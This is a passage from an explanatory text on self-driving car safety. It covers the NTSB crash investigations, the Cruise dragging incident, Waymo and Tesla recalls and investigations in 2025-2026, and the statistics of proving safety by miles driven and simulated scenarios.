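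A benchmark can also be too easy to separate good planners from mediocre ones. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports that a planner which follows its lane and checks for collisions nearly solves Val14, the most widely used nuPlan test, and beats several learned systems. The other cars in that test keep to their lanes and follow simple rules. The paper therefore introduces 1,000 scenes with merges, blocked lanes and dense traffic. The rule-based planner scored 92 on Val14 but only 24 on the new scenes, among the same kind of rule-based cars. The two scores use different formulas, and the selection favoured scenes that require a turn or a lane change, which this planner cannot make. Still, the new test leaves far more room for improvement. The best planner, which switches to a self-play network when its rules find no safe path, scored 48.

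## What failed in the investigated crashes of 2016 to 2023

Many of the automated cars on public roads have had a person behind the wheel to catch the software's mistakes, whereas driving benchmarks score a car that drives alone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated three fatal crashes of such supervised cars in detail. The NTSB is an independent federal agency that determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but does not assign blame. A fourth crash, in San Francisco in October 2023, involved a robotaxi run by the company Cruise with nobody at the wheel. Most of what the public knows about that crash comes from investigators Cruise hired.

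### Williston, 2016: a truck across the road

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, which steers within the lane and holds a set speed, slowing when needed to keep its distance from the car ahead.

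The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reports no sign in the car's records that its camera and radar identified the trailer. Autopilot therefore did not slow the car, the collision warning did not sound, and the automatic emergency brakes did not engage. Tesla had designed the warning and the brakes for vehicles ahead in the same lane. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, asked a dozen manufacturers about the automatic emergency brakes they were fitting at the time, and none said it had designed them for crossing traffic.

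Tesla told drivers in its manual to use automatic steering only on highways with entry and exit ramps, where traffic does not normally cross. This restriction was part of the system's operational design domain (the conditions in which it is meant to work), but the software did not enforce it. The road near Williston had ordinary junctions, yet the software classified it as a "preferred roadway" and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there.

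The two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds before the collision. The Tesla's driver neither braked nor steered. Autopilot monitored his attention by measuring the turning force of his hands on the steering wheel, which it detected for a total of 25 seconds in 37 minutes. It displayed seven visual warnings and followed six of them with a chime. He always responded before the second, louder chime, which allowed the sequence to start again. The NTSB could not determine what he was doing instead of watching the road.

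The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on automation as the probable cause. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system where Tesla had warned against it. NHTSA had closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect.

### Mountain View, 2018: the space between two lanes

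On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X approached a fork on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. A paved triangle separated the through lanes from a left exit and ended at a concrete barrier. In *Tesla crash*, Wagman (2020) uses the car's log to describe the last seconds before the crash.

About 5.9 seconds before impact, the car was following another vehicle when Autopilot steered left, towards the triangle. Roughly a second later, Autopilot lost the lines of its own lane and began to follow lines further left. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it accelerated from 62 mph towards the 75 mph the driver had set. By 3.5 seconds it had detected a clear line again, and the car was almost centred between the two lines that border the triangle, as if the triangle were a lane. The car hit the barrier at 71 mph without a warning or any braking.

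NTSB staff could not say exactly why the Tesla had steered left, but they thought that faded lane lines, bright sunshine and the vehicle ahead had probably all contributed. The Tesla accelerated to return to its set speed. That makes sense when the vehicle ahead has moved out of the way, but here the Tesla itself had left the lane.

The driver had a game open on his phone and did nothing to avoid the barrier. Tesla blamed the crash on his inattention. But according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*, Autopilot had steered towards the same area days earlier, and he had corrected it in time. He had also told relatives that this had happened there more than once.

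The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* lists Autopilot's steering error and the driver's distraction and overreliance on the system as the probable cause, and ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. The driver's injuries were worse because an earlier crash had wrecked the cushion in front of the barrier.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with no past

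Five days before the Mountain View crash, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. None of these sensors reported a fault. The table is based on data in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In the table, "Other" means an unknown object.

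| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
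| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

Software has to compare an object's current position with earlier ones to work out which way it is moving. Uber's software stored the earlier positions but, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, stopped using them whenever the object's classification changed. After each change, it treated the woman as a new object with no known speed or direction, and usually predicted that she would stay where she was.

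When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted movement by combining the new positions with a goal it assigned to each type of object. For a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along that lane. The software therefore alternated between predicting that she would stand still and predicting that she would travel parallel to the car, while between 3.9 and 1.5 seconds before impact she crossed most of a lane about four metres wide.

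Classifying her as a pedestrian would have helped only if the software had done so consistently. Uber had not included crossing a road away from a crosswalk among the software's possible goals for pedestrians, so the software could have predicted her path only from her observed movement. Uber knew that people cross roads this way. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had reported occasional jaywalkers, and it had trained operators for such encounters.

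### The second without braking

The software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then followed these steps:

1. It held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during this time, but received no alert.
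2. If the maximum permitted braking could still prevent a collision after that second, it braked that hard.
3. If a collision was no longer avoidable within those limits, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually.

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the pause because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently. But the third step ruled out hard braking when the software expected a crash, even though a slower impact would have been less dangerous.

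The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank commands from both. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system would have begun to brake 1.4 seconds before the impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a track test supported its results. The Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed.

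The operator, who was alone in the car, had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering in time.

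Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash. A camera recorded the operator's face, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The operator had driven the route 73 times in automated mode without a reprimand, and Uber had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over with someone under the car

On 2 October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the other vehicle was one car length ahead of the Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then moved again with her trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet (about six metres), according to Luu's notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report for Cruise. She survived with injuries.

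The second movement was an attempt to pull over. After a minor collision this is reasonable, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another. It is dangerous when somebody is under the car, so the software has to identify the kind of collision. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise also hired, found that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. As a result, the car continued when it should have made an emergency stop.

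The manoeuvre thus depended on the car's perception when a collision had made perception unusually difficult. A more cautious rule would have kept the car still until something confirmed that it was safe to move, but more stopped cars would have blocked traffic.

No operator was in the car to override it. On the morning after the crash, Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The department later said Cruise had not told them about the dragging, and on 24 October it suspended the company's driverless permits, according to Cruise's own statement. Cruise did mention the dragging in a later report to NHTSA. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

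The evidence on the Cruise crash is weaker than for the three NTSB cases. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the firm's report contains almost nothing about how the two companies dealt with each other. Koopman (2024), who analysed the crash from the published reports, notes that the public version of Exponent's technical findings is redacted.

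### Which causes were specification failures

The table sorts the causes by the five explanations used for the stop sign example. The last column is partly inferred from how such software usually works, because the public findings seldom describe how a company built a component.

| Crash | What went wrong | Explanation | Learned or programmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston | The car did not detect a crossing trailer | Lack of capability | Unclear |
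| Williston | Autopilot worked on roads that the manual excluded | Specification failure | Programmed |
| Williston, Mountain View | Autopilot treated hands on the wheel as attention | Specification failure | Programmed |
| Mountain View | The car followed the wrong lines | Lack of capability or specification failure | Probably learned |
| Mountain View | The car sped up after leaving its lane | Specification failure | Programmed |
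| Mountain View | The car did not brake for the barrier | Lack of capability | Unclear |
| Tempe | The classification kept changing | Lack of capability | Probably learned |
| Tempe | The software discarded her earlier positions and did not expect jaywalking | Specification failure | Programmed |
| Tempe | The software held back braking | Specification failure | Programmed |
| San Francisco | The software misjudged where the woman and the car were | Lack of capability or sensor fault | Unclear |
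| San Francisco | The car pulled over after a serious collision | Specification failure | Probably programmed |
| Williston, Mountain View, Tempe | The person in the driver's seat was not watching | Human supervisor's lapse | Neither |

The NTSB did not attribute any of the three crashes it investigated to a broken sensor or a coding error. The scheme does not cover the truck driver, the damaged barrier in California, or the jaywalking pedestrian, who had methamphetamine in her blood.

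The clearest specification failures were in rules that people wrote. Uber's software followed its braking rule exactly, with a result that nobody at Uber wanted. No investigation showed that a network had learned an unintended cue, as ALVINN did with the grass. The Mountain View crash comes closest, because painted lines normally mark a lane but there marked a space between lanes. However, poor visibility could explain the error equally well, and Tesla's training data are not public.

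Uber designed its software to leave emergencies to the operator. This plan broke down in the design of the supervision, but the plan was part of the specification. The braking rule depended on an attentive human. Uber then removed the second operator, rarely checked on the remaining one and gave her no alert until 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Supervision clearly affected the outcome. At Mountain View, the driver had corrected much the same steering error days earlier. This shows that the error did not have to lead to a crash, but also that the system made it whether or not he was watching.

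Better perception might have been enough to prevent the Tempe crash. Uber replayed the sensor data through its September 2018 software and reported that the software classified the woman correctly at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began to brake with more than four seconds left. However, Uber had changed the classification, the path prediction and the braking rules together, so the replay cannot show how much each change contributed. The NTSB expected a system still in development to misclassify objects, but criticised Uber for not providing enough other protection for when this happened.

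The NTSB traced much of this to a weak safety culture. Uber's division had no corporate safety plan and no staff with a background in safety management, and it did not follow its own drug-testing policy after the crash. These findings help explain why a known gap such as jaywalking stayed in the software and why nobody noticed the operator's habits. The specification failures also mattered, since a company with better safety management would still have needed a different braking rule. Cruise's conduct towards regulators cannot have caused the dragging, because it came afterwards.

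### Why supervisors stop watching

People tend to monitor a reliable machine too little, which psychologists call automation complacency. The NTSB cites evidence of it from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are poor at watching for rare failures and get worse as the failures become rarer, so better software can make the person supervising it less reliable.

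Improvement can even increase the number of errors that nobody catches:

uncaught errors per mile = errors per mile × share that the supervisor misses

Suppose that a system makes one dangerous error every 100 miles and its supervisor misses 1% of them. One error then goes uncaught every 10,000 miles. If engineers reduce the errors to one every 1,000 miles but the supervisor, now bored, misses 20%, one goes uncaught every 5,000 miles. The software has become ten times better, and the car twice as dangerous. (The numbers are invented, and a smaller drop in attention would leave the car safer than before.)

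The crashes fit this pattern but are weak evidence for it by themselves, because investigators examined trips that ended badly and people also use phones while driving ordinary cars. The Tempe operator put her phone in place before the trip began, so boredom during that trip cannot be the whole explanation. The main evidence that automation itself reduces attention comes from the experiments.

The crashes provide good evidence about how Tesla monitored drivers' attention. Fortune (2019) reports that in a January 2018 crash in Culver City, California, Autopilot detected the driver's hands for only 51 seconds of the last 13 minutes and 48 seconds, and not at all in the final 3 minutes and 41 seconds. It had given four visual warnings and one audible one. Insurance Journal (2018) reports that the Mountain View driver had his hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds, and his last warnings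 had come more than 15 minutes before the crash. He was probably playing a game. The system allowed long periods without hands on the wheel, and a driver could meet its requirements without looking at the road.

In 2017 the NTSB called steering force a poor substitute for measuring attention and recommended that manufacturers find a more effective method. Cadillac was already introducing a system that used a camera to track the driver's head. In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot hit a semi-trailer in Florida, with no sign of the driver's hands on the wheel in the last eight seconds before the crash. At a meeting in 2020, the NTSB's chairman said that Tesla, unlike five other manufacturers, had ignored the board's 2017 recommendations (Insurance Journal, *Safety Board Hits Tesla Autopilot Design, Regulator’s ‘Misguided’ Approach*, 2020).

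Tesla had meanwhile shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before a warning. In the Williston car, the first warning came after one to five minutes at speeds above 45 mph. An update later in 2016 reduced this to two or three minutes and disabled automatic steering for up to an hour after three warnings. According to Wagman, an update after the Mountain View crash reduced it further, to 10 seconds at 90 mph and 60 seconds at 25 mph. None of these changes addressed where drivers were looking.

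### What the 2023 recall changed

NHTSA found no defect in Autopilot in 2017, but it opened a new investigation in August 2021. The new investigation covered roughly 1,000 crashes, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for an over-the-air software update. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024). When NHTSA closed the investigation, it concluded that in some circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant human supervision.

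The update added checks for drivers who used automatic steering outside controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls such as lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to automatic steering, according to the recall notice quoted by Teslarati. The NTSB had gone further in 2017, recommending that software prevent drivers from using such systems outside the conditions they were designed for. The recall still allowed drivers to use automatic steering on roads other than controlled-access highways.

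NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, as having received the update. It is much less clear whether the update kept drivers attentive. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall and listed 20 crashes. The agency objected that part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it.

The regulator also tested cars before and after the update. It found no difference in when the warnings began if the driver-facing camera was covered, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). This suggests that the update did little for drivers who block the camera, but the result does not apply to cars whose camera has a clear view of the driver.

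The 20 crashes show that the update did not prevent every crash. Determining whether crashes became rarer requires the number of miles people drove with Autopilot before and after the update. The NTSB had recommended in 2017 that NHTSA make manufacturers report this mileage.

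## Road rules that deployed cars broke in 2025 and 2026

A driverless car can repeatedly break traffic law without hitting anyone. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's robotaxis drove past school buses that were letting children on or off, and into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. Waymo changed its software in both cases, but more violations followed. Its mandatory recall reports describe how the software went wrong in more detail than companies usually disclose.

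### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has swung out its stop arm, a stop sign on a hinge. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street facing the right side of such a bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then turned right to clear the corner of the bus, crossed in front of the bus near students who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side.

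NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had features to stop the car from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A release of 20 August 2025, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September, changed the way the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The violations then came about as follows:

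1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its lights flashing.
2. The new predictions led the software to conclude that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The software moved the car to get out of the way.
4. The car drove past the bus while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

Making way for a bus is normally good driving, but nobody at Waymo wanted it to override the duty to stop, so this is a fairly clear specification failure. The two rules had conflicted in the software for some time, but the conflict did no visible harm until engineers changed a different component.

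Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while investigating a rise in school bus incidents. Between 5 and 17 November, the company released a software fix that prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over making way. On 10 December it filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

### Violations after the fix

By then, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations in that city alone. It asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. In an email of 24 November, published as *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo would comply. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district also told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo said it believed the update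 had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

The update took 12 days to reach the whole fleet, so it is unclear how many of the November incidents involved updated cars. In its recall report, Waymo lists 12 traffic citations that it linked to the defect, the last on 14 November. That figure is lower than Austin's count of 19 because not every violation leads to a citation.

A later violation, in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026, had a different cause. A Waymo car stopped for an oncoming bus, and its software prompted a remote assistance agent in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus, four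 of them before the agent replied.

In this case the car did not move off to make way for the bus, so the November fix may well have worked as intended. The same violation happened because a person gave a wrong answer, and the design let that one answer release a car that had already stopped correctly.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the agency's filing dates "a majority" of the incidents it had identified to after 17 November 2025. The total is hidden, so published counts of violations after the fix cannot be checked against NHTSA's own. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête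 sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

Most of the incidents happened after the fix, so the violations continued, but the fix may still have made them less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete. If NHTSA's later incidents come from 30 weeks of school, there would be ten incidents after the fix for every nine before it, even if the fix had cut the weekly rate by two-thirds. Growth in the fleet's mileage would raise the later share further. The query is meant to establish what caused the later incidents, which matters more than their share of the total.

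### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway violations followed a similar course. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons for the violations in May: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first would be a lack of capability, and the second would be a specification failure like the one with the school buses. Waymo joins the two reasons with "and/or", so the report doesn't show how many of the seven cars had each problem.

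The remedy addressed both problems by improving the recognition of construction zones, giving them more weight relative to other hazards, and making the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it handled planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update.

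Eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the fleet's exposure to such lanes, but three days later three cars drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

A day later, a Waymo car tried to overtake a traffic break. In a traffic break, a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, often so that crews can clear debris or an accident ahead. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

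On 11 November, California's DMV restricted Waymo's driverless freeway operations, citing the construction zones and calling the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction applies to both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for carrying the public and one for testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It stays in force until Waymo corrects the problems.

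On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Each covers 4,488 vehicles. Some news reports give the number as 3,871, but that is the figure for the June recall, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The November figure is higher because it includes vehicles with Waymo's sixth-generation system as well as its fifth.

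| Recall | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Software update, complete before the filing |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Software update, complete by 29 June |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving; a software remedy still in development on 30 November |
| Traffic directed by hand, November 2026 | 4,488 | Software update, made before the filing |

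Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus defect, and none from the closed-lane incidents of October and November.

### Tesla's red lights and poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver assistance system for city streets and highways, and a person in the driver's seat has to supervise it. NHTSA opened two investigations of it about a year apart. The first, in October 2024, covered about 2.4 million cars and followed four crashes in which sun glare, fog or dust had reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA examined whether the system could detect when visibility had become too poor for its cameras and respond appropriately.

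The second investigation, opened in October 2025, covered traffic violations by about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA had 58 reports of cars running red lights, moving into oncoming lanes or breaking similar rules while the system was engaged. Both investigations began as preliminary evaluations, the agency's first formal step. Opening one does not mean the agency has found a defect.

Several Teslas ran the red light at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. The error was repeatable, and NHTSA noted that Tesla had since taken action to address it there. A correction at one junction gives little evidence of how the system handles similar lights elsewhere.

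These reports differ from the Waymo cases because a supervising driver could have intervened, and because the problem usually involved an ordinary traffic light or lane marking, both of which are very common in training data. Reports involving poor visibility are more like the Waymo cases, since poor visibility changes what a driver should do on an otherwise familiar road.

### Rules that apply when no collision threatens

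School buses, lane closures and traffic breaks temporarily change the usual rules of the road. A car can drive around a parked bus until the bus's stop arm comes out. Cones mark a painted lane as a work area. A car can usually change lanes to pass a slower one, but not when the slower car is a police car weaving across all the lanes to create a traffic break.

Hogan, a motoring journalist, argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that driving is as much social behaviour as rule-following. When he first encountered a traffic break, he had never heard of one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. Hand signals raise further problems because a self-driving car may lose sight of the officer, or the person waving it through a red light may not be an officer.

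Such situations are rare. At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet drove roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and mid-November 2025, or about 1.5 million for each of the 12 citations. The fault would barely change an average over all that driving, so training that reduces the average error can leave it uncorrected, as with the bridges on ALVINN's highway.

The recordings may also show drivers breaking the rule. Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin, so a network trained to imitate the traffic there would learn to pass it too. Waymo has not disclosed whether its training data include such examples or whether it filters them out. It considered how often people pass school buses illegally when it decided on the recall. But because so many drivers break this rule, doing better than they do is a weak standard.

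Systems do not learn these rules from collision penalties either. A car can pass a hundred stopped buses without touching anyone, and a reward or test based only on crashes and progress would count each pass as a success. Waymo noted in its recall report that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people kept working while its cars drove past the buses. That lowers the danger, but the law requires drivers to stop because a child may run out from a spot nobody can see. Workers behind cones similarly rely on the lane being empty. Because a car can break such rules without crashing, Waymo's low published crash rates cannot show that its cars obey them.

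### Why a patch can miss the behaviour

A software update can reach thousands of cars within days, so what engineers learn from one car's mistake can benefit all of them. Human drivers cannot be corrected this way. However, an update corrects only the cause that engineers have found, and a violation can have several. The November fix for the school bus violations addressed a conflict between two priorities, but it could not prevent a remote agent from misidentifying a bus.

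Testing on the reported scenes has a related weakness. Suppose that engineers replay the 13 freeway incidents of April and May 2026 with new software, and it handles all of them. If those incidents were a random sample of closed lanes, the highest failure rate q still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, would satisfy

(1 − q)¹³ = 0.05

which gives q ≈ 21%. And the incidents fell on only three days, and cars that meet the same cones on the same night are hardly separate tests. With three independent scenes instead of 13, q rises to 63%. Waymo presumably tested on many more scenes than these, but its recall reports do not say how many or how varied they were.

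Some remedies keep the car away from difficult situations, in effect by narrowing its operational design domain. Waymo did this in spring 2026, after finding that its cars might slow down for standing water on a fast road and then drive into it. According to NHTSA, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy. Halting freeway driving works the same way. These restrictions protect people immediately and are sensible while engineers look for a better solution, but the car is no better at recognising a flood or a closed lane and will fail again wherever the map or the forecast is wrong.

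A new release can also introduce a fault, as in August 2025, when new predictions triggered the old feature for making way. Each update therefore needs tests of old behaviour as well as new, including in components that nobody has changed.

Outsiders cannot easily judge from the freeway record whether a patch worked. Waymo reported 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The rate per mile may have fallen a good deal, because Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the first period and its fleet was larger in the second. The public has no count of the closures its cars passed correctly. Hogan expects Waymo to solve these problems one recall at a time. The school-bus citations seem to have stopped in March, which gives him some support, but the second freeway recall came less than six months after the first.

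### What is unknown about the learned parts

None of this shows that a trained network caused the violations. Waymo's system is largely learned, and companies usually use a network to predict what other road users will do. But the recall report mentions only "changes to the method", which could mean new training data, a different network or a rewritten rule. Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank in both the school-bus recall and the June freeway recall.

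The remedies are just as unclear. Waymo could have given school buses priority by adding a written rule or by retraining a model with different examples or rewards. A written rule would work whenever the software recognised the bus and its signals. Retraining might also help with buses that look unfamiliar, but its effects are harder to predict.

The cars drove past the buses despite Waymo's separate checking layer. Either this layer lacked the rule, it received wrong information about the buses, or something else overrode it. The recall report does not mention the layer.

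Tesla has disclosed even less about the violations its cars were investigated for. It has described the city-street part of Full Self-Driving, since version 12, as a single end-to-end network trained on video clips, so learning is more likely to have contributed to those red-light violations than to Uber's braking rule. But without the training data, nobody outside the company can tell whether the network had learned to respond to an unintended cue at the Joppa junction or had misread the light.

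## How testing measures safety

Outsiders who cannot inspect a company's software can still count its cars' crashes and divide by the distance driven. This works equally well for learned and programmed systems. But deaths are so rare, even among human drivers, that a fleet has to drive an enormous distance before its death rate can be estimated reliably.

### 275 million miles without a death

Traffic crashes in the US killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate a lower death rate.

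As with the replay of Waymo's 13 freeway incidents, a record without failures may be due to luck. For 95% confidence, the distance of n miles must be so long that a fleet no safer than human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering it without a death. If every mile carries the same independent risk, this means

(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

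Over roughly 275 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is a minimum. A single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, so it would probably fail the test. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distance at which a safer fleet would have an 80% chance of demonstrating its advantage:

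n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (H − λ))²

Here H is the human death rate, λ is the fleet's, and the two constants set the 95% confidence and the 80% chance. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer takes 11 billion miles, and showing that it is 5% safer takes 215 billion. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing a 20% lower injury rate would take only 161 million miles. This is why most of the statistical evidence on driverless cars concerns injuries.

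### Miles driven on old software

This calculation assumes that neither the car nor its pattern of use changes, according to the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). A software update breaks that assumption. On a strict view, the count then restarts at zero, because the new version might have a fault that the old one lacked.

According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo reported 170.7 million driverless miles up to December 2025. By the end of June 2026 it had reached 271.3 million. At that pace, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months. No company could wait that long between updates, because it would have to leave every known fault in place until the test was over.

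Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. It notes that safety researchers do the same when studying automatic emergency brakes from several manufacturers. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the fleet's effect so far, but a poor way to check the newest release. If a fleet has driven 250 million miles on old software and 20 million on a new version that crashes twice as often, the pooled crash rate is only 7% higher than the old software's rate. The old miles are evidence of the new version's safety only if other tests show that it is at least as safe as the old one.

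### Test tracks and simulated scenarios

On a test track, engineers can repeat a dangerous situation using real brakes and sensors, with a dummy in place of a pedestrian. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's Mcity track. The system demonstrated 6 of the 14 driving skills they examined and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

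Such tests can quickly expose a bad system, since at that rate it would crash about three times in 1,000 miles. They are much less useful for confirming that a system is good, because a track has room for only a limited number of scenarios, and a developer who knows them in advance can tune the software to pass.

Simulation covers many more situations and can concentrate on the rare ones. The overall crash rate is a sum over scenarios,

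crashes per mile = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

where f is how often a scenario occurs per mile and c is the chance that the car crashes in it. Imagine that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 100,000 miles. Meeting a thousand such pedestrians on the road would take 100 million miles, but a simulator can produce a thousand variations overnight. If the car hits two of them, this scenario adds one crash every 50 million miles. (The numbers are invented.)

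The accuracy of the result depends on the estimates of f and on how realistic the simulated pedestrians and sensor data are. Driving benchmarks share this weakness. The sum also leaves out any scenario that nobody thought to include. Uber's engineers knew about jaywalking but left it out of their software's predictions, so they might well have left it out of a list of test scenarios too.

### Reconstructed crashes and an attentive driver

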